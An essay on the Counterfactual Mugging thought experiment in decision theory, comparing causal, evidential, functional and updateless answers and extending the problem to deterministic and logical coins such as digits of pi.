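# Counterfactual Mugging with deterministic and logical coins

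## Counterfactual Mugging and the main answers to it

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. An honest forecaster who is very good at predicting people's choices tosses a coin. It lands tails, so the forecaster asks the agent for a small sum of money. Had it landed heads, the forecaster would have given the agent a large sum, but only if the forecaster had predicted that the agent would pay the small sum on tails. Should the agent pay?

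Counterfactual Mugging is a case where two ideas of rational choice that usually agree in daily life give different answers. Under the first, an agent picks the act that looks best given everything it now knows, and under the second, it follows the rule that looked best before it knew the outcome. Later writers replaced the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a particular digit of pi is even, and asked whether the agent should still pay when the other result was never possible. Most of the arguments about this harder case were first made about the coin.

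### The problem and its arithmetic

Vladimir Nesov (2009) described the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A being called Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Whether you pay will affect nothing else. Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can compute what you would do on tails even when the coin lands heads and it never asks. You know that Omega tells the truth, and you will never see it again.

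Omega is the *predictor*. Tails is the *asking outcome* and heads is the *reward outcome*. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does for each possible observation. Here, only what it specifies for tails matters.

Nesov notes that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party that would cost you $1,000 if you ever refused Omega's request. Binding yourself like this before the choice arises is called *precommitment*. Nesov rules it out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so if you pay, it has to be because of how you reason when Omega asks.

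Take the view from before the toss. The probabilities an agent holds before it sees some piece of evidence are its *prior*, and here the prior gives each side of the coin one half. The policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands on either side. Now take the view from after the toss. *Updating* means revising one's probabilities in the light of what one has observed. An agent who sees tails raises the probability of tails from one half to one, the $10,000 drops out of the sum, and what remains is a certain loss of $100 against a certain loss of nothing.

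Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If being a payer raises the chance of the reward on heads by *q*, the policy of paying gains 0.5 × 10,000 × *q* and costs 0.5 × 100, so it breaks even at *q* = 0.01. A predictor only slightly better than guessing is therefore enough, and those who refuse to pay don't do so because the odds are poor.

Josh von Korff, then a physics student at Berkeley, had described a similar case before Nesov. A reader of Nesov's post pointed to a 2007 report of it by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. In von Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny, and the god gives the traveller a gold coin only if he would have given a beggar the penny. Von Korff's rule was to choose now the plan for all one's future decisions that maximises expected utility, and then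 to stick to it, which means giving the penny. But his traveller goes out every day, so a generous one eventually receives gold. Nesov's case has only one meeting, so someone who is asked to pay and does so gets nothing back.

### What the decision theories recommend

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent values an act by its effects. When the request comes, the toss and the forecast have already happened, so the only effect of handing over $100 is losing it, and the agent refuses. She may still wish she had been the kind of agent who pays. If she learned of the game before the predictor studied her, she would sign Nesov's contract, because signing would then help cause a favourable forecast.

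Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news. Evidential agents do well in Newcomb's Problem, the best-known puzzle about predictors. There an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000, and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. Taking only the opaque box is therefore excellent news about what it contains. In Counterfactual Mugging, however, the agent already knows how the coin landed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the evidential rule as maximising expected value given both the act *and the observation*. Once the agent has observed "tails", paying is only news of being $100 poorer, so the evidential agent refuses too. Similarly, in a version of Newcomb's Problem with two transparent boxes, an evidential agent who sees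 that both are full takes both.

The remaining three theories come from a group of writers who wanted a rule that an agent would have no reason to rewrite. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* represents the agent as a computation that may also be running, in effect, inside the predictor. According to his paper *Timeless Decision Theory*, this yields the one-box answer to Newcomb's Problem and mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In an earlier forum post with the same title (2009), he gave a version of Counterfactual Mugging with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000. He called "Yes" the only reflectively consistent answer, meaning the only one that an agent who expected many such offers would not want to program out of itself. But he admitted that he had no general theory that produced this answer. By the time Omega asks, the agent already knows how the coin fell and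 that it will not get the million, and he could find no formal way to make a choice in one state of knowledge depend on the odds in another.

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares presented eight years later, has the agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. When the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines changes in everything that depends on the function, including other people's predictions of it. In their blackmail example, a program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000 to stop it. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. A functional agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, because an agent whose function outputs "refuse" never gets the letter. It would still refuse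 if the blackmailer wrongly expected payment in 0.09 per cent of cases and this was clearly one of them. Refusing would cost $900 on average (0.0009 × $1,000,000), while paying would cost $1,000.

Applied to the coin, the same reasoning leads to payment. The agent imagines her function returning "pay" on tails, the forecast on heads changes to match, and the average comes out at $4,950. This works only if the calculation keeps the coin's original odds. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a 2023 paper, classifies decision theories on two separate axes. The first is whether the theory connects a choice to its results in an evidential, causal or functional way. The second is whether the agent conditions on its observation before it chooses (*updateful*) or not (*updateless*). Together the axes give six theories, and in this problem the second axis determines whether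 the agent pays. An agent who is both functional and updateful understands that the predictor is modelling her, but she still conditions on tails and keeps her $100.

*Updateless decision theory* takes its name from that axis. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) modeled the agent as a program that takes its memories and sensations as input and returns an output. The agent has preferences about how the whole world runs and considers every place in that world where its output matters. Dai wrote Counterfactual Mugging as a few lines of code, in which Omega asks on heads and rewards on tails. The agent starts with $100. If it gives the money, it ends with $0 on heads and, assuming an accurate predictor, $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way, so giving is better by the familiar $4,950 on average. The agent includes both outcomes in this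 calculation even when it knows which one occurred.

An updateless agent can still learn from experience, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must forecast each draw. The best rule to choose at the start is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn. An updateless agent follows this rule, so it makes the same forecasts as an agent that updates. The two behave differently only when the agent's response to one observation affects what it gets under another. Gary Drescher, who had devised a related problem, compared it with Nesov's and described what they share in the same terms. He and Nesov both decide by the coin's original odds, although the agent knows how the coin landed.

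### The case for paying

The simplest argument for paying starts from precommitment. Almost anyone who heard of the game beforehand would commit to paying. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed. Real commitments take foresight and cost money, but an agent who acts as she would have committed herself to act gets the benefit without either. They add that a sound decision theory should endorse its own use, whereas an agent who follows causal decision theory would rewrite herself to stop following it if she could.

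Their argument from the value of information also carries over. Suppose the evidential agent may answer Omega's request before she learns how the coin fell. She says yes, and her expected gain is $4,950. If she learns the result first, she refuses on tails, Omega foresees this, and her expected gain is zero. She would therefore pay up to $4,950 to avoid learning a relevant fact, which is awkward for a theory of rational choice.

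A reader of Nesov's post put the point in more everyday terms. In this version, Omega apologises to you because the coin came up heads and you would have received $10,000, but Omega worked out that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays on tails, and to be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin comes up tails.

The problem does not depend on a supernatural predictor like Omega, since card players make the same kind of choice in ordinary games. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems about agents who are part of the world they reason about, describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to Counterfactual Mugging. Alice draws a High or Low card and may show it. She is tempted to show a low card, but if she always does so, hiding a card reveals that it is high. To keep her high cards secret, she must also hide her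 low ones, accepting a worse result when she holds a low card for the sake of the case where she would have drawn a high one.

The comparison with other puzzles where paying looks wise is weak, though, because payers in those puzzles get something for being payers, while the person Omega asks for $100 has got nothing and never will. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, a driver rescues you from the desert only if she foresees that you will give her $1,000 in town, so the person who pays in town is alive because of being a payer. In the transparent version of Newcomb's Problem, the agent who leaves the $1,000 behind can see the million dollars they are getting. Payers in Counterfactual Mugging end up richer on average over both sides of the coin, but everyone who actually has to pay ends up poorer.

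### The case against paying

The refuser argues from the fact that the coin did not land heads. She can grant that paying was the better policy, that she would have signed the contract, and that refusing would have cost her $10,000 on heads. On her view, a policy is a means to good results, so there is no reason to stick to it once the results are in. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning, and he sharpened the question with a postscript in which the coin is deterministic.

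Defenders of paying often reply, as Yudkowsky did, that an agent who expects many such offers would modify itself to pay. This is right about future offers, but a refuser can agree, resolve to pay from tomorrow on, and still keep today's $100, because today's coin has already been tossed.

A better reply changes the game so that the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands. In this version, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, the predictor then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on the other side. An agent who pays on both sides gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one who considers only the side she sees refuses each time and gets nothing. So the fact that the other side did not happen does not always justify ignoring what one would have done there. This does not settle Nesov's case, because a refuser may say that she would pay in the symmetric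 game, but not in his, because paying in the symmetric game leaves her with real money.

Paying is harder to defend when the stakes are higher. One reader of Nesov's post proposed an Omega who, on tails, asks you to murder fifteen people. The expected value can still favour agreeing if the reward on heads is large enough, and a few readers cheerfully accepted. Another objected that anyone who seems to face such a request has more likely gone mad than met Omega. That is sensible in real life, but it doesn't answer the puzzle, which assumes that Omega is honest. A separate doubt is whether predictors who reward payers are any more likely than predictors who reward refusers. Compared with the murder version, the original asks for only a small loss of $100, which may partly explain why people so readily say they would pay.

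*Embedded Agency* describes updateless decision theory as an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but one that makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might meet. Nesov's agent foresaw nothing, so an updateless agent in its position has to work out afterwards what a better-prepared earlier self would have chosen. For a fair coin, this is a one-line calculation.

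### Binding oneself and resolute choice

Academic philosophers were debating the value of binding oneself to a choice in advance before Counterfactual Mugging was proposed. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, studied puzzles with infinitely many choices. In one, Satan cuts an apple into a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers Eve the pieces one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many she loses Eden, which is worth 10. Whatever she does about the others, one more piece makes her better off, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, quotes their diagnosis: "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind." On their view, Eve reasons correctly but lacks the useful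 ability to bind herself.

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can use the same defence. She would have bound herself to pay if she could, but she couldn't, so her average loss shows only that contracts are useful. Meacham thinks this defence fails because a problem in which Eve can bind herself has extra options, and doing well in that problem does not excuse doing badly in the original. Doing badly might be excusable if every decision rule led unbound agents to disaster, but he constructs one that does not. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent scores each complete strategy by her initial probabilities and initial values, then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. She therefore acts as she would have bound herself to act. This is very close to updateless choice, which Dai had already reached by thinking about agents as computer programs.

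Meacham distinguishes his rule from the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, who also defend acting on an earlier plan when present considerations weigh against it, an idea known as *resolute choice*. These theories require the agent to have made a plan. Nesov's agent never had the chance to make one, so resolute choice doesn't apply to her. The cohesive rule still applies because it requires no plan, foresight or willpower.

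Even the ability to bind oneself helps only some agents. Meacham describes a Newcomb predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. A causal agent sees no way to influence that forecast, so she has no reason to bind herself and takes both boxes. Likewise, if Omega had settled its forecast before the causal agent existed, she would not sign Nesov's contract, even with plenty of notice.

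Several people objected to Meacham that it is not reasonable for an agent to follow her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. He answers that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the objection assumes what it needs to prove, and that we should judge a rule by whether its prescriptions look right. He concedes that his own rule's prescriptions do not always look right. Under it, an alcoholic should go to the bar as part of a strategy of not drinking, although she expects to drink once she is there. He also leaves open whether the initial probabilities are the first the agent ever had, those she ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal observer in her place. For a fair coin the choice hardly matters, since all three should give heads a probability of one half.

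## Physical, deterministic and logical coins

The case for paying gives each side of the coin a probability of one half, and so far it has not mattered where that probability comes from. The way the coin would land may not have been settled in advance, or it may have been settled by facts the agent didn't know, such as how hard somebody flicked it. Nesov raised this second possibility when he first described the problem. Later the same year, he replaced the coin with a digit of pi, which could never have had another value.

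### Three kinds of coin

A coin has *objective chance* if its odds are a fact about the world and not only about what somebody knows. The standard example, from quantum physics, is a photon that reaches a half-silvered mirror and either bounces off or passes through. On many accounts, nothing beforehand determines which it does. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* uses this "quantum coin" and distinguishes it from a classical one. The reason is that on the many-worlds interpretation both results occur, each in its own branch of reality.

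A *deterministic coin* is a physical coin whose result follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before the toss. Someone with exact measurements of the thumb, the coin and the air could have predicted the result. The agent assigns heads a probability of one half because she lacks those measurements.

A *logical coin* is a mathematical fact used as a coin, such as whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even. The agent already has enough information to work out the digit, since the definition of pi determines it and a short computer program can compute it, but she hasn't done the calculation. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called *logical uncertainty*.

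Nesov's original coin was already deterministic. In a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*, he asks the reader to assume that the coin gives the same result in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe. If Omega had used the photon and many-worlds were true, someone who paid $100 could say that another version of her really did receive $10,000, and that she had made a small sacrifice for a large gain elsewhere. The postscript removes this justification, because practically no version of her receives the money and anyone who still pays is giving up $100 for a reward that the past had already ruled out.

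Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic coin has any real chance of landing the other way. David Lewis treated chance as relative to the history of the world so far. In the same spirit, Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out that deterministic laws combined with the initial conditions seem to give only chances of zero or one. On this view, a coin that came up tails never had any chance of heads. The opposing view ties chance to a coarser description of the toss that leaves out the exact motion of the thumb, so the chance of heads stays at one half. The payer doesn't have to take a side, because the one half in her calculation is her own prior probability, whether or not the coin itself had that chance.

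A real chance of one half also doesn't settle what an agent should do once she knows the result. In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a time traveller who offers you a game with a fair coin, in which you win $2 on heads and lose $1 on tails. The traveller adds that he has already seen all of today's fair coins land tails. The game has an expected value of 50 cents based on the chances, but you know that you will lose a dollar if you play. The person Omega asks for $100 faces the same conflict between the odds and the known result, and she would still face it if Omega used a photon instead of a coin.

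### Logical Counterfactual Mugging

Nesov, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009), changed only the coin. Omega tells you that it has just found the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because 8 is even, it asks you for $100. If the digit had turned out to be odd, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on learning that it was even. Even is now the asking outcome and odd the reward outcome. (The digit really is 8, not counting the 3 before the decimal point. The next one is 5.)

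An agent who hasn't worked out the digit and has no other evidence about it assigns probability one half each to even and odd. The policy of paying is then worth $4,950 on average, as before. When a reader asked Nesov whether he would pay, he replied that he thought the case was essentially the same as the original, so one probably should, though he had changed his mind a couple of times. His doubt was about human psychology, because a person's brain may stop caring about the alternative once she learns the digit.

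Nesov aimed the example at the common intuition that a coin could land either way but "a logical truth couldn't be either way." The intuition depends on what "could" means. If it means that the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world left both results open, then a deterministic coin couldn't have landed either way, and the contrast with the digit disappears. If it means that both results are consistent with what the agent has observed, then the coin could have landed either way and, in a looser sense, the digit could have been odd or even, since none of her observations tells her that it is even. The contrast holds only if "could" means that one can describe the other result in full detail without contradiction. Coins and digits do differ in this way, but anyone with this intuition still needs to explain why the difference should decide whether to hand over $100.

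In the discussion under his post, Nesov later proposed that what "could" happen is whatever an agent considers as a hypothesis while deciding, so a mathematical statement could go either way just as a coin could. Wei Dai thought this conceded more than necessary. In his view, an agent can accept that the digit couldn't have been different and still act on her ignorance of its parity. Dai's version seems better to me than it may first appear, because it doesn't require changing ordinary mathematics and still explains why an agent would pay.

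His agent has an unusual reason for her ignorance, though. She suspects she may be running inside Omega's simulation, where the digit would look even whether or not it was.

In another comment under the post, someone asks whether Nesov would still pay if the fact were that 0 is even. That fact is no more necessary than the parity of a digit of pi, yet almost nobody feels inclined to pay. The inclination to pay in the pi case therefore seems to come from not having known the answer, and hardly at all from a belief that pi might have been different.

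Nesov suggests putting ordinary chance back into the digit by treating its position, 10,000, as the thing that varied. If Omega had picked the position at random, it might have picked 10,001 and found an odd digit, so you could have received the reward without anything impossible happening. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, reach a similar view from physics. They hold that all the probabilities people use in practice go back to quantum events. A fair bet on the digits of pi looks like a counterexample, because no physical process affects the digits. They answer that such a bet is really about how somebody chose the digit. It is fair only if the choice has no connection with the digit's value, and they trace that lack of connection to quantum events as well. So a digit chosen by dice is effectively a physical coin, and only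 a digit fixed in advance, without a random draw, is a purely logical one.

### Missing information and missing computation

Chris Leong compared the two kinds of coin in 2020. He argues that in a deterministic universe the physical coin could only have landed as it did, in response to the objection that it could have come up tails while the digit could not have been odd. In both cases, then, the agent is considering something that was never going to happen, and she notices no contradiction. She misses it in the coin's case because she lacks information about the world, and in the digit's case because she lacks processing power.

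Leong grants that one difference remains. Two complete and consistent worlds fit everything the agent knows about the coin, one with heads and one with tails. Only one such world fits everything she knows about pi, and the other seems consistent only to someone who hasn't done the calculation.

This difference doesn't change the agent's calculation before she knows the result. She is equally ignorant in both cases, the stakes are the same, and a contract to pay would look equally attractive. Abram Demski suggested an example that supports treating the two cases alike. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice hides her low cards so that hiding a card doesn't reveal a high one. Suppose a computer deals the cards by a fixed rule that neither player can predict. Her card is then a mathematical fact, but she has the same reason to hide it.

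The difference does matter when someone asks what would happen in the world that didn't occur. If the coin could have landed heads, that world has a definite history, so there is a fact about what Omega would do in it. But a world where an even digit is odd contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that Omega pays those who refuse. Leong answers that Omega can predict how the agent would respond to the *message* that the digit is odd, instead of examining such a world, because the agent could receive that message even though it is false.

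### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

A wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, credits the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, the symmetric game in which Omega asks on both sides and rewards those who would have paid on the other, to Leong and to a forum user called Cousin_it, who came up with it independently. There are four policies:

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average |
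|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The second and third rows are each an ordinary Counterfactual Mugging, with a loss on one side and a large gain on the other. Paying on both sides means accepting both muggings, and the gain from each more than covers the loss from the other. The name comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betraying a partner leaves you better off whatever the partner does. Here, if you hold fixed what you would do on the other side, refusing always leaves you $100 better off. But if you refuse on both sides for this reason, you get nothing.

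The logical version has the same table, with "even" and "odd" in place of heads and tails. Omega tells you the parity of the 10,000th digit, asks for $100, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if told the opposite. One of the two columns now describes something impossible, but this matters little because someone who always pays nets $9,900 in the real column. Her payoff depends on the impossible column only through how she would respond to a false message. Leong concludes that one should pay in this version, and therefore in Logical Counterfactual Mugging too.

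That last step is the weak one, and Demski objected to it on the refuser's behalf. The refuser's reply about the coin also applies to the digit. In Logical Counterfactual Mugging, she would receive the $10,000 only if an even digit were odd, so the sure gain that justified paying is missing.

Demski also pointed out that an evidential agent might collect the $9,900 without being updateless. If she believes she would act the same way on both sides, then paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails, and so that the reward is coming. Joe Carlsmith discusses a purer case in *Can you control the past?*, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs with exactly the same inputs. Each program's move is conclusive evidence of the other's, and Carlsmith concludes that you can in a sense "control" events you don't cause. The evidence is weaker in the coin game,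 where one version of the agent sees heads and the other sees tails. One proposed repair weakens it further by asking for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, so that an agent willing to pay the smaller sum might not pay the larger. But the repair doesn't answer Demski's first objection, since paying on both sides still brings a sure profit.

Leong's later post *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the reward with a threat. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells you how the coin landed and asks for $1. If Omega predicted that you wouldn't have paid, it does $1 million worth of damage to you. One reader refused to pay, arguing that any punishment would depend on a version of himself who didn't exist. The reply was that Omega would correctly predict this refusal and punish him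 in the real world. Another reader thought that a threat changes the problem, since giving in to extortion encourages more of it. Leong answered by stipulating that nobody will ever find out and that Omega will never do it again.

Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates games like these from the original. He calls a case "all-upside" when the updateless policy does better on every side, and "mixed-upside" when it gains on some sides and loses on others. He thinks a decision theory should handle all-upside cases and can do so with firm guarantees, while mixed-upside cases call for compromise. Logical Counterfactual Mugging is mixed-upside, so those guarantees don't cover it.

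### What an agent may hold fixed

The refuser can argue that, when comparing options, she should hold fixed every fact her choice cannot affect. This is a more careful principle than ignoring whatever didn't happen. The coin has already landed tails, so she holds that fixed and keeps her money. Philosophers have found that this principle has problems in a deterministic world, even without a predictor.

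Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) begins with a puzzle about determinism. If you had blinked once more just now, either the distant past or the laws of nature would have been different, because together they determined how many times you actually blinked. Yet it is natural to think that both would have been the same. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) states the difficulty in terms of choice. You have no causal control over the past or the laws, but together they settle what you will do, so if you hold both fixed, your choice cannot vary.

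Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010) turns this into a bet. Suzie believes in determinism and must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P says that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2. Nothing she does can affect that state, and whatever it was, Bet 1 pays $9 more, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But she can work out beforehand that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1. She could win the $10 only by taking Bet 1 when the past and the laws determined that she would take Bet 2, which would violate the laws. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 is a bet against laws she is certain of.

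The problem also arises without determinism. Ahmed describes a second pair of bets for a world with chancy laws, where the past matches the agent's choice only 80 per cent of the time. The bet that causal decision theory recommends wins $3 with probability 0.2 and loses $1 with probability 0.8, for an average loss of 20 cents, while the other bet gains 20 cents on average.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved a more general result using two choices about raising a hand. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. In the first choice, you care only about speaking the truth, and raising your hand affirms D. It seems clear that you should raise it. In the second choice, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand. You strongly want H to be true, and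 you slightly prefer not to raise your hand. Causal reasoning implies that you should keep your hand down, because you can't affect the state of the world in 1900.

Elga shows that no theory can give both answers if it values an act by averaging over outcomes, weighted by their probability on the supposition that you perform it. Evidential decision theory and the main causal theories all work like this. Write P_raise and P_down for your probabilities on the two suppositions. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true. If you keep it down, H can be true only if D is false. The second answer, given for every size of the two preferences, requires H to be no more probable on raising than on keeping the hand down. Together these give

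P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).

Affirming D is the better bet only if P_raise(D) is greater than P_down(not D). Elga also shows that if neither supposition changes your probability for H or for D, your probability for D can't exceed one half. Anyone more than 50% confident in a deterministic theory therefore has to let either the past or the laws vary with her choice.

The possible repairs are all contested. Elga, a causal decision theorist, lists several but doesn't choose one. Fusco rejects Elga's assumption that the agent must evaluate both choices from the same starting probabilities, because in causal decision theory an agent's growing confidence about what she will do can change which act looks best. Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, offer two repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds to the standard account of what would have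 happened, even though the bet is an ordinary one that doesn't involve a digit of pi.

These results weaken the refuser's general principle, but they don't show that she should pay Omega. Suzie gets into trouble because the facts she holds fixed already settle her choice. The coin landing tails doesn't settle whether the refuser hands over $100, so she can hold it fixed and still compare both options. Ahmed's diagnosis even supports refusing, since he thinks causal decision theory goes wrong by looking beyond the actual world, and in the actual world paying Omega costs $100 and brings nothing.

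The cases are a stronger objection to the idea that sensible deliberation never involves impossibilities. If an agent is a deterministic program, its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi. When it compares paying with refusing, it considers at least one option that it cannot take. Nesov pointed out in the discussion of his logical version that an agent reasoning about its own options already treats a mathematical truth as something that could turn out either way.

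## What the predictor computes when the other outcome is impossible

When the digit of pi is odd, the predictor has to decide what the agent would have done in a contradictory world where it is even. The agent has the same difficulty imagining her reward when the digit is even. One participant in the discussion under the 2012 forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* noted that each world looks equally impossible from the other, which makes the problem about as hard to state as to solve.

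The thought experiment specifies what the predictor has to determine but not how, and the best policy depends on the method. As before, the predictor asks for money if the digit is even and decides whether to give the reward if it is odd. The 10,001st decimal digit of pi is 5, so a predictor who uses that digit has to determine whether the agent would have paid if it had been even. To compare methods, suppose that the agent can calculate the digit before she answers, but that whoever chooses her policy in advance cannot, and gives even and odd a probability of one half each.

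### Running an exact copy

The most literal method is to run an exact copy of the agent, ask it to pay and see whether it does. The copy calculates the digit the same way the original does, so if the digit is odd, the copy finds that it is odd.

Wei Dai saw how to exploit this in the exchange that led Nesov to write up the logical version. Dai's agent calculates the digit when asked for the $100 and pays only if it is odd. If the digit is even, the real agent keeps her money. If it is odd, the copy finds this out and pays, and the predictor gives the real agent $10,000. This policy is worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying. Dai concluded that the agent should use her own calculation, since she wins either way.

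Nesov replied that this predictor has answered the wrong question. It promised to reward her for what she would do if the digit were even, but it has found out what she does when the digit is odd. I think he is right. The method is well defined, but it rewards an agent who never pays when the predictor really asks, so a good policy no longer requires a costly act. A reader of the 2012 post described the same problem. If the agent always verifies the digit, the question "would you have paid if it had been even and you had verified this?" has no answer when the digit is odd, because verification would have shown her that it was odd.

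### Surgery on the code

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov has the predictor change the copy's code before running it. Suppose the agent's program contains a procedure, Pi(n), that calculates the nth digit of pi. Dai's policy then takes one line:

```
if Is_Odd(Pi(10001)) then give $100
```

Run as it stands, this program calculates 5, finds that 5 is odd and pays. Nesov's predictor first cuts out the expression Is_Odd(Pi(10001)) and puts the constant "false" in its place:

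```
if false then give $100
```

The altered program never pays, so the agent gets no reward. If she had written "if not Is_Odd(Pi(10001))", the same replacement would have produced a program that pays, and she would have received the $10,000.

The predictor replaces Pi(10000) with 7 in the agent's code. The result is an ordinary program that differs from the original, so the predictor doesn't have to believe anything false about arithmetic. When a reader asked what would happen if the agent's code told it to pay on finding a proof of a contradiction, Nesov answered that the replacement introduces no contradictions.

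The average value of each policy, for an agent who calculates the digit, is as follows:

| Policy | Exact copy | Copy after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the calculation gives "even" | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the calculation gives "odd" | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

With surgery, the agent does best by paying when she finds that the digit is even, just as with a coin. Dai's agent, who suspects that she is inside the simulation, is in this position, and Dai described her as uncertain about her own source code. His first version of updateless decision theory assumed that an agent knows its own code, so it would need an extension to cover this case. He thought an extension was possible but hadn't worked out the details.

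Surgery is difficult because the predictor has to find the right place to cut. A coin's result enters the program as a single input, as does the position of a randomly chosen digit, but the parity of a fixed digit might not appear as a separate expression. Nesov admits that the programmer could have written the calculation in obfuscated assembly, low-level code that is deliberately hard to read. He answers that the problem itself determines which part is relevant, because asking what the agent would do if the digit were even means asking about whatever in her program represents that fact. This describes what the predictor should look for but doesn't give a method for finding it.

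One of his readers raised the simpler case of what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal, a digit at a time, gets 30 + 8 = 38. A machine that multiplies in binary never works out 3 × 3 along the way, so there is nothing to replace and it still gets 39. Nesov asked "Which 3*3?", since the question makes sense only for a particular system in which one can locate that fact. But then two calculators that give the same answer to every real sum can differ on the impossible one. With pi, too, an agent might calculate the digit by two methods and refuse to pay if the results differ. If the predictor alters only one result, the copy refuses because of a discrepancy that the real agent would never see.

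Soares and Fallenstein ran into this obstacle in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* when they tried to define the best decision for an agent that is a program. They use *counterpossible* to mean a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something logically impossible were true. Their first attempt uses a graph in which one node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm, and arrows lead from it to everything that depends on that output. To evaluate an option, the agent sets the node to that option and follows the effects along the arrows. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs, both moves depend on the same node, so the agent compares 2 units of value for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

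This works once the graph is drawn, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general way to draw it. A general method would have to recognise that two physical systems run the same algorithm, even when one is written in another language or obfuscated. Recognising copies would not be enough, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Other programs might be correlated with the agent's without referring to it. Nobody has a rule for how changing one mathematical fact should change the others, and a predictor who performs surgery on a tangled program also needs such a rule.

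### Sending a message

The predictor can avoid surgery by running an unaltered copy of the agent on the message "the digit is even", whether or not the message is true. Leong later relied on this method. Dai observed that this version has an objective answer, because a program does something definite on any input it can receive. If the agent can't check the message before answering, she is in the same position as with a coin.

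An agent who can calculate the digit has a better policy. Suppose she hears that the digit is even and calculates that it is odd. She knows that the predictor would not lie to her in reality, so she concludes that she is the copy. Paying costs a copy nothing, so she pays. If her calculation agrees with the message, she concludes that the request is real and refuses. This is Dai's $5,000 policy again, and the predictor's honesty makes it easier to carry out, because the copy can infer from a false message that she is a copy.

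The advantage over always paying is small and depends on accurate arithmetic. Let *e* be the chance that the agent gets the parity wrong, and suppose the copy makes mistakes at the same rate. The checking policy is then worth

0.5 × (1 − *e*) × $10,000 − 0.5 × *e* × $100 = $5,000 − $5,050*e*,

which is more than $4,950 only if *e* is below about 1 per cent. Someone working out the 10,001st digit by hand should just pay, while a computer should check.

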